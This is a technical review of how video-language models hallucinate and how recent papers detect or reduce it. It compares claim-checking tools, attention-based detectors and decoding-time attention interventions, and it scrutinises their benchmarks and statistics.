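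Imperfect pairs can still be useful overall. When Zhang and colleagues added LLaVA-Video-178K to a model's training data, its score on Video-MME rose from 54.1% to 63.2%. The model could also have hallucinated more about absent objects, which Video-MME wouldn't reveal because it is multiple-choice and every question has a correct option. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on equally many pairs, with a known number of unsupported pairs in one set, and then ask both copies false-premise questions.

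Bad pairs may do less harm in a test set, at least when the aim is to rank models. Hu and colleagues compared scores on their questions before and after people corrected them. On the short montages, the five closed models scored 1.5 to 3.3 points lower with the uncorrected questions, but their order stayed the same. Errors might change the order in a test of hallucination. If the answer key says that the cat knocked over a flowerpot, but the video shows no cat, a model that replies "there is no cat" is marked wrong, and a model that accepts the false premise may be marked right.

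## Testing tools that check answers against the video

A hallucination is easier to miss when it comes with a timestamp, because the citation makes the claim look verified and few people will play the clip. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) examined 11,943 claims from an AI search system that cites videos as its sources. Between 3.7% and 18.7% of the claims had no support in the cited video. A tool that checks answers has to compare them with the frames, which most filters on generated training questions don't do. It splits the answer into claims, finds the frames that each claim depends on, and decides whether those frames support it.

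### Splitting an answer into claims

The sentence "A woman in a red coat feeds a cat on the balcony" is false if the clip has no cat, even though most of it is right. *CRAFT* therefore has its model write each claim as a single statement that the video either supports or doesn't. Each claim includes its source video, timestamp and type of evidence, such as the picture, on-screen text or speech. The type of evidence matters because a frame can't confirm what a speaker said.

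Splitting a description into small claims can also hide errors. *FIFA* (Jing, Lai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a video with two people, one in red clothes and the other in a blue hat. If a description puts both items on one person, small claims such as "someone wears red clothes" and "someone wears a blue hat" still pass. FIFA therefore also checks larger claims that combine the details of an event.

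FIFA also records which claims depend on others. "The dog is white" can only be true if there is a dog, so if the claim that there is a dog fails, the claim about its colour fails too. Yoon and colleagues used the same idea when they asked whether there was a cat before asking about its breed. FIFA's score for the whole answer is the share of claims that pass.

FIFA checks each claim by turning it into a yes/no question for a video model. The best of the six models that Jing and colleagues tried, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, answered 80% of these questions correctly. At that accuracy, if an answer makes ten true claims and the checker's errors are independent, all ten will pass only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

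### Three designs on the same 40 claims

Kumar's *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (August 2026) compares three ways of making the final decision. The test system, GroundedVQA, takes a frame every five seconds from *Big Buck Bunny*, a ten-minute animated film, and a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, captions each frame. For each question, the system retrieves the five captions closest in meaning. A chat model with 3 billion parameters then writes an answer as a list of timestamped claims, and the checker goes back to the frame at each timestamp.

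Kumar wrote 12 questions, which produced 40 claims. Five factual questions produced 19 claims, and five false-premise questions, such as one about the colour of a car in a film with no car, produced 14. The other two, about what happens at the very beginning or end of the film, produced 7.

The simplest design gave Qwen2-VL-2B the frame and the claim together, with a prompt asking whether the image supported the claim. The model output "yes" all 40 times. When the claim was that the car was blue and the frame contained no car, it still output "yes" and repeated the claim as the reason. Kumar attributes this to the leading question, but a strong bias toward "yes" would produce the same results.

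In another design, Qwen2-VL-2B captioned the frame without seeing the claim, so the claim could not influence the caption. The chat model then judged whether this *blind caption* supported the claim. With a strict instruction, it rejected all 40 claims, in one case because the claim used the word "squirrel" and the caption used "squirrel character". When Kumar told it to tolerate paraphrase, it accepted all 40.

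The design that worked kept the blind caption but replaced the chat model with a small classifier trained for *natural language inference*. Such a classifier compares two texts and chooses one of three labels. For the caption "A grey cat sleeps on a sofa", these would be:

- *Entailment*: the claim must be true if the caption is. Example: "There is a cat on the sofa."
- *Contradiction*: the claim and the caption can't both be true. Example: "The sofa is empty."
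- *Neutral*: the caption doesn't settle the claim. Example: "The cat belongs to a child."

GroundedVQA accepts a claim only if the label is entailment. If the cited frame does not entail the claim, it also checks the sampled frames five seconds before and after.

| Type of question | Claims | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
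| False-premise | 14 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 11 (79%) |
| Beginning or end | 7 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the 11 flagged claims on false-premise questions were neutral, meaning the captions neither supported nor contradicted them. This happens because captions describe what is in a frame and rarely mention what is missing. For example, "A squirrel sits on a branch" neither supports nor contradicts "The car is blue". If the checker had flagged only contradictions, it would have caught 4 of the 14.

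### Doubts about the GroundedVQA result

Kumar reports two conflicting overall flag rates for the classifier, 0.68 in one table and 30% in another. The label counts support the 30% figure, with 12 of 40 claims flagged. A rate of 0.68 would mean about 27 flagged claims. Even if these included every claim from the false-premise questions and the questions about the beginning and end, at least six would have to be factual claims, which would contradict the main result. The 0.68 may come from a different run.

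Kumar also manually checked the three unflagged claims in answers to false-premise questions and judged them truthful. One question asked who the human character was, although the film has none, and the answer said that the character was peeking out from behind a rock. A character in the frame was doing that, but someone who had asked about a human would probably take the answer as confirmation that the film has one.

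The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence for the checker than it seems. The chat model wrote its claims from Qwen2-VL-2B's captions without receiving the frames, and the checker compared those claims with a new caption of the same frame by the same model. The two captions are probably similar, so a claim that stays close to the original caption will usually pass, even if that caption was wrong. If Qwen2-VL-2B mistakes a rock for an animal both times, the checker will accept the false claim that the frame shows an animal.

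The checker might also raise more false alarms in a system that answers directly from the frames, because the answer can include a true detail that a short caption leaves out. The classifier would then label that claim neutral and flag it.

A frame can also support a claim but be the wrong frame for the question. GroundedVQA retrieves captions by meaning, so a question about the end of the film can return a scene from the middle. A claim about that scene may be true of the cited frame. Six of the seven claims about the beginning or end passed the check. For these questions, the checker could catch some mistakes by using the frame's timestamp.

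The rates are also very rough because there were so few claims. Catching 11 of 14 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 49% to 95%, and no false alarms in 19 claims is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 18%. The real uncertainty is larger, because several claims came from each question and every question was about the same cartoon.

### VidHalLoc

In *Can We Trust Video Hallucination Detectors?* (September 2026), Chen, Mahmood and Dras tested checkers on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, VidHalLoc, has 2,000 cases from 1,090 real videos, which average about 50 seconds. Each case pairs a correct answer with a false one that differs in a single detail. In one case, the correct answer describes people riding horses through shallow water, and the false one describes them leading the horses. The checker judges the two answers separately. As in VideoHallucer, the main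 score counts a case only if both judgements are right, so random guessing would score 25%.

Each of eight kinds of error has 250 cases. Five concern what is in the scene: whether something is there, what kind of thing it is, how many there are, what it looks like and where it is. The other three concern actions, the order of events and camera movements. AI agents wrote the cases. In a sample of 800, the labels for the kind of error matched one author's labels 98.75% of the time.

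The four dedicated detectors were FIFA, Owl-Con, PAC-S and EMScore. Owl-Con is a 7B video model trained to judge whether a video supports a sentence, while PAC-S and EMScore measure how similar the video and the text are, using versions of CLIP. The researchers also tested eleven general models and video agents by asking them directly whether the video fully supported the answer. The main scores come from 800 of the cases, 100 of each kind:

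| Checker | Correct answer accepted | False answer rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 84.6% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 95.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 92.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.9% | 83.4% | 73.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 72.4% | 25.6% | 2.1% |
| FIFA | 44.3% | 88.9% | 34.6% |
| Owl-Con | 67.5% | 59.3% | 33.1% |
| PAC-S | 47.8% | 56.9% | 7.3% |
| EMScore | 66.6% | 37.1% | 6.5% |

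The general models' scores suggest that Kumar's direct question failed because the model was weak. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B accepted 72% of the correct answers and 74% of the false ones, so its judgments were about as uninformative as Qwen2-VL-2B's. The same kind of question worked fairly well with Qwen3-VL-8B and better with Gemini 3 Flash.

PAC-S and EMScore did worse than guessing because they gave both answers in a case nearly the same score, so a single threshold accepted or rejected both. They still scored the correct answer higher in about 60% of cases, and FIFA did so in about 75%, counting ties as half. But in ordinary use a detector has only one answer to check, so it needs a threshold that works without a comparison.

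FIFA's main fault was rejecting correct answers, and small errors on individual claims may explain much of this. Chen, Mahmood and Dras set its threshold at 0.8, so an answer with four claims passes only if all four do. If its video model rejects one true claim in five, a correct four-claim answer would pass 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, close to the actual 44%.

The gap between FIFA and Gemini doesn't show that splitting answers into claims is a bad idea. FIFA used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to analyze the video, and the other three detectors are built on still older models. Running FIFA with Gemini 3 Flash as its video model would test the method more fairly.

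The detectors' weaknesses depend heavily on the kind of error. These are the shares of cases where they judged both answers correctly:

| Kind of error | Owl-Con | FIFA | PAC-S | EMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something is there | 67% | 39% | 1% | 4% |
| How many there are | 48% | 56% | 13% | 6% |
| Action | 21% | 31% | 4% | 8% |
| Order of events | 12% | 21% | 0% | 1% |
| Camera movement | 20% | 13% | 4% | 3% |

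PAC-S and EMScore don't represent the order of events explicitly, so they have little basis for distinguishing "she sat down and then ate" from "she ate and then sat down". The strongest general models also did poorly on changes over time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 56% on actions in captions and 59% on questions about camera movement. The average score across all fifteen systems was 54.5% for errors about what is in the scene and 35.0% for the other three kinds of error.

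### Checking errors that models really make

VidHalLoc's false answers are short and contain one deliberate error. *VidOmni-Bench* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) instead used mistakes that models made on their own. Five models wrote detailed captions for 500 videos lasting from 4 seconds to 90 minutes, and five annotators judged every sentence. On average, 24% to 45% of the sentences in a caption were wrong, depending on the model.

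When models then checked these captions sentence by sentence, Gemini 3 Flash did best. It caught 39.9% of the wrong sentences, and 54.7% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. That is clearly better than flagging at random, since about 35% of all sentences were wrong. More frames did not clearly improve results, and larger models improved more on static details than on order or causes. The much better result on VidHalLoc may therefore be weak evidence of how well models check long captions of long videos.

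Models did even worse on their own captions. Gemini's F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was above 40% on other models' captions but fell by nearly half on its own captions. Kim, Chang and colleagues call this a self-preference bias. A simpler explanation is that the model misreads the frames the same way when captioning and when checking. Gemini's captions also contained the smallest share of wrong sentences, which makes a high F1 harder to reach. Whatever the cause, it seems safer to check a model's answers with a different model.

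### Marking the unsupported words

A more precise checker would mark only the unsupported words. In *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning*, Nakada, Saito and colleagues (2025) collected 1,167 video captions with at least one hallucination, and annotators marked the hallucinated words. They separated *contradictory* content, such as "a man" when the video shows a girl, from *invented* content, such as "in the school" when nothing in the video shows the location. These two categories correspond roughly to the labels contradiction and neutral.

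The researchers tested five 7B video models on 500 of the captions. Without special training, two of them couldn't produce usable output, and the best of the others marked 15.2% of the faulty passages exactly. For training, the researchers had Llama 3.3 insert errors into 10,000 captions that matched their videos well. After this training, VideoLLaMA3 marked 30.1% of the passages exactly and 45.6% at least partly.

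VideoLLaMA3's reported accuracy of 82.9% on individual tokens is misleading. Only about 21% of the tokens were hallucinated, so a model that marked no tokens as hallucinated would score about 79%. Recall and precision are more informative. VideoLLaMA3 found 34.3% of the hallucinated tokens, and 68.6% of the tokens it marked were hallucinated.

Training on 500 human-annotated captions worked about as well as training on 5,000 captions with inserted errors. One possible reason is that Llama 3.3 inserted the errors without access to the videos, so some of them may have matched the video by chance.

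*DetailVerifyBench* (2026) sets the same task for long captions of still images. The model must copy the caption word for word and add only tags around the hallucinated parts.

### Using the model's own attention

All of these tools need another look at the video, but some detectors use only signals from the model while it writes. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, introduced the *Prelim Attention Score* at Los Alamos National Laboratory and tested it on still images. It measures how much attention an object's name pays to the words that the model has already written:

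PAS(k) = (1/H) × the sum of A_h(k, j) over all heads h and all earlier answer tokens j

Here k is the position of the object's name, H is the number of attention heads in the language model's first layer, and A_h(k, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j. A high score is meant to show that the model is predicting the object from its own earlier text. For example, after writing "plate" and "fork", it may add "knife" without detecting one in the picture.

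PAS had an average AUC of 0.85 across three 7B models and two image collections, compared with 0.72 for the internal confidence measure of Jiang and colleagues. PAS also needs no extra run of the model. The laboratory's news release, which appears in Clark (2026), *Seeing Or Guessing?*, suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging.

However, PAS may mostly measure how far into the caption a word comes. Models tend to invent more objects late in a caption, where each word also has more preceding words to attend to. Chen, Yang and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026). For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the word's position alone had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.840 for PAS.

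The researchers then removed the sentences before an object's name in captions by LLaVA-1.5-13B, which lowered its PAS. Replacing those sentences with uninformative text had hardly any effect, and they attribute about 98% of the drop to position. PAS also detected hallucinations almost as well when they replaced the photo with a blank grey image but kept the caption. When they asked the model to describe the smallest or least obvious objects first, it invented objects earlier, and PAS's accuracy at detecting them fell to near chance.

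Other internal signals do respond to the picture. With the blank image, internal confidence and the model's output probabilities could no longer detect hallucinations, as they should. Combining all seven detectors with word position gave an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.83 for position alone, so the detectors may still be useful together.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues did not test PAS on question answering, and its formula makes it poorly suited to short answers. The first token of an answer has no earlier answer tokens to attend to, so its score is always zero, which indicates the lowest risk of hallucination. If a user asks for the colour of a car that isn't in the video and the model replies "red", PAS would not flag the answer.

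## Changing how the model uses frames while it answers

Several recent methods intervene while the model is answering, rather than checking its answer afterward, and don't require retraining. They also help test what causes hallucinations. If a model hallucinates less when its attention covers more frames, narrow attention may have contributed to the errors. An early attempt, Vista-LLaMA (2024), treated every visual token as equally distant from the word being generated, but it required retraining.

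### Three proposed faults

Suppose a model receives eight frames from an office. A woman sits reading in frames 1 to 4, stands up in frame 5, opens a door in frame 6 and walks out in frame 7. Frame 8 shows the empty room. A user asks whether she stood up before opening the door. These invented figures show how the model might divide its attention among the frames, in percent:

| Proposed fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
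|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation on one frame | 65 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixation on similar frames | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Order fades in later layers | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

In the first row, the model relies mainly on one frame. In the second, it uses four frames, but they all show the same thing. In the third, the weights look normal and the middle layers encode which event came first, but that information weakens before it reaches the output layer.

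### Choosing the answer with the broadest attention

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SmartSight*, link hallucination to the first two faults. Their method has the model start ten different answers and keeps the one whose attention is spread most widely, without changing the attention itself.

It measures the spread by entropy, which is low when a few items receive most of the weight. The score is the entropy over frames plus the entropy over segments, which are groups of similar neighbouring frames. If frames 1 to 4 form one segment, the first row of the table scores 1.33 + 0.78 = 2.11, the second 1.75 + 0.53 = 2.29, and the even spread 2.08 + 1.39 = 3.47. Frame entropy alone would put the second row fairly close to the even spread.

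To save time, the method scores each unfinished answer once the model's attention to the video has stayed low for ten tokens, then completes only the best one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that point came about a fifth of the way through an answer.

This method raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 60.4% to 63.1% on the yes/no questions of *EventHallusion* (2024), a benchmark with unusual events such as a sheep on a skateboard. The model's score on Video-MME, which tests ordinary video understanding, also rose, from 54.8% to 56.2%.

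The results for captions are less convincing. On VRIPT-HAL, which compares captions with human references, the F1 score rose from 47.9 to 50.0. The gain came from recall, which rose from 35.6% to 38.5%, while precision fell from 75.0% to 73.8%. The other two models in the main comparison showed the same pattern. The captions covered more of the video, but a slightly larger share of their content was wrong.

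Broad attention may also be a result of a thorough answer rather than its cause, because an answer that mentions events from the whole video has to draw on the whole video. The score does help to choose among the ten answers, since choosing at random gave an F1 of only 41.2. But most of the improvement over a random choice only makes up for the quality lost by sampling instead of always taking the most likely next word.

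### A favourite position

In *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed how the models distribute attention across frames. They call the frame that receives the most attention the *anchor frame*. It was usually frame 1 of 8 in Video-LLaVA and frame 7 in LLaVA-NeXT-Video, largely regardless of the video. When they replaced the anchor frame with a black image, the same position still received the most attention.

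High attention to a frame therefore doesn't show that the model used what the frame depicts. This is fairly clear for frame 1, since a black first frame contains nothing about the video. Frame 7 is harder to interpret, because even a black frame's tokens can collect information from earlier frames, as the last frame's tokens do in Qwen2.5-VL. Strong attention to a late position may partly help the model read those earlier frames.

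To test whether the anchor does harm, Liu and colleagues hid its tokens from the language model in nearly every layer. LLaVA-NeXT-Video's pair score on VideoHallucer rose from 27.1% to 29.3%, a gain of about 21 of the 976 pairs. Hiding frame 4 instead of the anchor lowered the score to 25.3%. The anchor seems to do slightly more harm than good in this model.

Their method changes the attention score z of each visual token before softmax, in middle-to-late layers:

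new z = z + (α + β × g) × |z|

Here g is 0 for the frame with the highest average score and 1 for the frame with the lowest. The setting α raises the scores of every frame, and β adds more for neglected ones. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a score of −1 in the top frame becomes −0.5, and a score of −2 in the most neglected frame becomes −0.2, so the neglected frame now has the higher score. But if the top frame scores 2 and the most neglected frame scores 1, they become 3 and 1.9, and the gap widens slightly from 1 to 1.1. So the method doesn't always balance attention across frames, although it did on average in Video-LLaVA.

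The two settings are useful for separating causes. Liu and colleagues tried each alone on Video-LLaVA, using VideoHallucer's questions about objects and timing:

| Setting | Anchor's share of attention | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 75% | 21.3% |
| α only | 56% | 37.6% |
| β only | 49% | 28.6% |
| Both | 20% | 43.2% |

Using α alone produced about three-quarters of the full gain, even though β alone reduced the anchor's share of attention further. If uneven attention were the main problem, β alone should have helped more than α alone. Much of the benefit may come from increasing attention to the video as a whole. *VADER* (2026), which shifts attention from the system prompt to the video, is consistent with this. Its reweighting alone, in a fixed set of layers, raised a model's VideoHallucer score from 51.4% to 54.6%.

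Even that wouldn't prove that too little attention caused the problem. Huang and colleagues attribute invented content to priors from pretraining that outweigh the visual evidence. More attention to the video could compensate for a strong prior even if the model's attention wasn't at fault.

Ordinary understanding declined little or not at all. Across the four main models, scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MVBench rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Answers took about 6% longer in a timing test on Video-LLaVA.

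### When more attention makes answers worse

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation*, use *contrastive decoding*. The model processes the question twice, once normally and once with weakened visual evidence, and the method favours words that lose support in the weakened version:

final score = (1 + α) × normal score − α × weakened score

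Suppose "yes" normally scores 3.0 and "no" scores 2.8. When the video evidence is weakened, "yes" still scores 3.0 but "no" drops to 2.0. With α = 1, the final scores are 3.0 for "yes" and 3.6 for "no". The answer changes to "no" because much of its support depended on the video, while the support for "yes" did not. A second rule excludes words that were very unlikely with the normal video.

The method weakens the evidence by slightly changing the visual tokens so that they receive less attention just before the answer. The VideoHallucer score rose from 27.9% to 32.0% for Video-LLaVA and from 52.0% to 53.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but fell from 26.4% to 25.7% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video.

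As a control, Cai and colleagues reduced attention in the weakened version by the same amount without changing the visual tokens. Video-LLaVA's score fell to 27.1%, below the unmodified model's, so the amount of attention alone can't explain the gain.

They also changed the tokens so that they attracted more attention, and had the model answer directly from them. Scores fell in three of four tests, including from 27.9% to 25.8% for Video-LLaVA on VideoHallucer. Yet contrastive decoding with these high-attention tokens as the "weakened" version also improved on the unmodified model in three of four tests. Contrastive decoding can therefore help even when the second version attends more to the video, so it is hard to treat a gain as evidence that the model had attended too little.

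This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result for α on the same model and benchmark, but the interventions differ. Liu and colleagues raised attention scores directly in many later layers, while Cai and colleagues altered the visual tokens. Where the extra attention goes probably matters too. In still images, raising attention to the object in question fixed about a quarter of the errors with detectable evidence.

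In Cai and colleagues' tests, the method raised all four models' scores on Video-MME and MVBench, which measure ordinary video understanding. The largest Video-MME gains call for some caution. Video-LLaVA's score rose from 26.2% to 32.9%, but the unmodified model had barely done better than guessing. In timing tests on two of the models, answering with the method took about 4 to 6 times as long as answering normally.

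Work on still images also casts doubt on total attention as a measure. Cao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *When Looking Is Not Enough*, asked LLaVA-1.5 whether a cricket bat was under the batter's body. The model wrongly answered yes, and its attention to the image was highest at the layer that produced that answer.

One proposal is to measure how sharply attention varies between neighbouring patches. For three patches in a row, the simplest version takes the first weight minus twice the second plus the third. Weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 give 0, while 0, 0.6 and 0 give −1.2, although the total is the same. Among hallucinated answers, the layer with the most attention to the image favoured the right answer in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 43% for the layer with the smoothest attention. The difference is large, but the questions are yes/no, so random choice would be right about half the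 time, and the layer with the smoothest attention may not reliably favour either answer.

### Spreading attention or concentrating it

*Unstitching the Chimera* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proposes nearly the opposite fault, the *chimera hallucination*, in which the model joins real segments from different chains of events into one false story. For example, it might say that a man in a cooking video burned his hand on a pan when the burn and the pan come from unrelated scenes.

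Their risk score rises when the model needs many segments to cover most of its attention, and when the frames it uses don't match those that gathered information in earlier layers:

risk = share of segments needed × (1 − agreement with earlier layers)

If it takes four of five segments to cover 80% of the attention, and the agreement is 0.6, the risk is 4/5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. When the risk is above 0.28, the method shifts attention in the middle layers towards a few segments. This raised LLaVA-Video-7B's accuracy from 76.6% to 80.2% on VidHalluc and from 73.2% to 75.1% on NExT-QA, a benchmark of ordinary questions. The method adds less than 5% to the running time.

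An answer with evenly spread attention would get the best possible score in *SmartSight* but could count as risky in *Unstitching the Chimera*. Some questions, such as how many times someone jumps, need several segments. Allowing for this cut the share of counting questions that the risk score wrongly flagged from 22% to 10%. The right spread presumably depends on the question, so neither broad nor narrow attention is always a fault.

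The same work includes a test of its explanation, in which the researchers played the frames in reverse. The method still raised accuracy, from 62.0% to 64.2%. Reversal destroys the original order of events, so this gain can't depend on restoring it. The researchers suggest that, with reversed frames, the method helps the model recognize objects and actions within single segments. It may do much the same when the frames are in their normal order.

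### Order that fades in later layers

Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, studied the third fault in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B. They gave each model a video and its reverse with the same question, and compared the hidden states at the final position. If h is the state for the normal video and h_rev the state for the reversed one, the difference is

τ = h − h_rev

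This difference, relative to the length of h, peaked in the middle-to-late layers and then shrank. The peak was much smaller for questions such as "Is this video filmed indoors or outdoors?", so it reflects the model's use of frame order, which depends on the question.

The method takes τ at its peak and adds part of it back in later layers. It needs a second, partial run on the reversed video. Average accuracy rose on all three benchmarks of temporal reasoning:

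| Model | TempCompass | TVBench | AoTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% → 75.6% | 44.6% → 46.6% | 54.5% → 57.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77.1% → 78.0% | 49.9% → 52.6% | 56.6% → 59.9% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 70.9% → 73.6% | 57.2% → 58.3% | 54.6% → 56.6% |

On MVBench, accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.7% for Qwen2.5-VL and stayed at 71.6% for InternVL2.5. The method therefore seems to preserve ordinary video understanding. Shin and colleagues did not test it on a hallucination benchmark, so it is unknown whether it also reduces claims about events the video does not show.

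Subtracting τ instead of adding it lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 36.3 points on changes in appearance and 27.4 points on the order of events, but by less than one point on recognizing actions and judging speed, which don't depend on the direction of time. This is the clearest causal result among these methods, because it shows that τ carries information about order that the model uses.

This is weaker evidence that fading causes the errors. Subtracting τ moves the hidden state towards the one for the reversed video, so the model should give the reversed video's answer whether or not anything had faded. The signal might also shrink harmlessly once the model has computed "yes" or "no" and no longer uses the details. If fading were the problem, matching the amount added back to the measured decline should help. Doing so gave 75.6% on TempCompass, compared with 75.4% for adding the same amount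 in every later layer.

*SPOD* takes a related approach, but derives its directions from differences between frames instead of a reversed video.

### Gains on the same benchmark

Most of these gains can't be compared, because the studies differ in models, prompts and scoring. However, three of the studies report results for similar models on VideoHallucer's paired questions. The figures below for Cao and colleagues are averages of their five category scores.

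| Study | Video-LLaVA-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 16.9% → 31.8% | 27.1% → 32.4% |
| Cai and colleagues | 27.9% → 32.0% | 26.4% → 25.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | 17.2% → 28.1% | 32.4% → 31.1% (DPO version) |

The unmodified Video-LLaVA scored 11 points higher in Cai and colleagues' tests than in Liu and colleagues', though both teams scored pairs the same way. That difference is larger than most of the gains in the table. The two methods also ended at almost the same score, so a better prompt or setup might produce much of the 15-point gain in the first row.

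Rebalancing the frames did better on LLaVA-NeXT-Video, where the starting scores in the first two rows are close enough for a rough comparison. However, in Liu and colleagues' own tests, an older contrastive method that distorts the video scored 34.5%, higher than the 32.4% for their method. The reweighting method published with VidHalluc barely changed the scores of either model in the first two studies.

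### Better answers, or more noes

A model that answers yes to almost every question can raise its pair score by answering yes less often, without getting better at recognizing what the video shows. A weaker yes-bias could explain part of Video-LLaVA's rise from 16.9% to 31.8%, but probably not all of it, because 31.8% is above the 25% expected from guessing.

The *EventHallusion* results support the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues' method raised Video-LLaVA's score from 41.2% to 77.5% on misleading questions, which suggest events that never happen, but lowered it from 58.0% to 46.6% on videos that mix common and rare events. A general shift towards "no" could produce this pattern if "yes" is more often right for the mixed videos. Qwen2.5-VL improved on both groups, from 88.2% to 90.2% and from 60.1% to 70.0%, so a shift towards "no" is a less likely explanation for its results. Its VideoHallucer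 gain, from 75.5% to 77.8%, is harder to interpret because Liu and colleagues scored the Qwen models only on questions whose right answer is "no".

Cao and colleagues' results probably contain a similar problem. They list an overall score of 52.2% for Video-LLaVA with their method, which can't be an average of the categories because the highest category score is 41%. For the unmodified LLaVA-NeXT-Video, they list an overall score of 60.9%, the same figure Wang and colleagues reported for that model on hallucinated questions alone. If the whole column shows accuracy on hallucinated questions, Video-LLaVA improved by 32.5 points on those questions but by only about 11 points on pairs. Many of the new "no" answers would then belong to pairs in which the model got the basic question wrong.

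Multiple-choice benchmarks don't reveal this kind of bias. Stable scores on MVBench show that a method didn't damage general understanding, but the model could still have started to deny things that are in the video. Reporting accuracy separately for the basic and hallucinated questions, before and after the change, would show whether this had happened.

### What the frames have to contain

All of these methods work with the frames the model already has. On *EventHallusion*, those frames seem to be enough for many questions. When Liu and colleagues raised the number of frames from 4 to 20, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved only from 65.5% to 67.7%. Their method reached 71.4% with four frames. The unusual events in these videos presumably last long enough to appear in a few frames.

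When an event falls between the sampled frames, changing the attention weights only redistributes attention among frames that don't show it. The best reply would be that the frames don't show the event. Training for answerability can encourage that reply, but none of these methods directly rewards it.

Even when one frame does catch a brief event, spreading attention across frames could make the answer worse. If only frame 5 shows the woman in the office dropping her keys, it is appropriate for the model to give that frame 65% of its attention.
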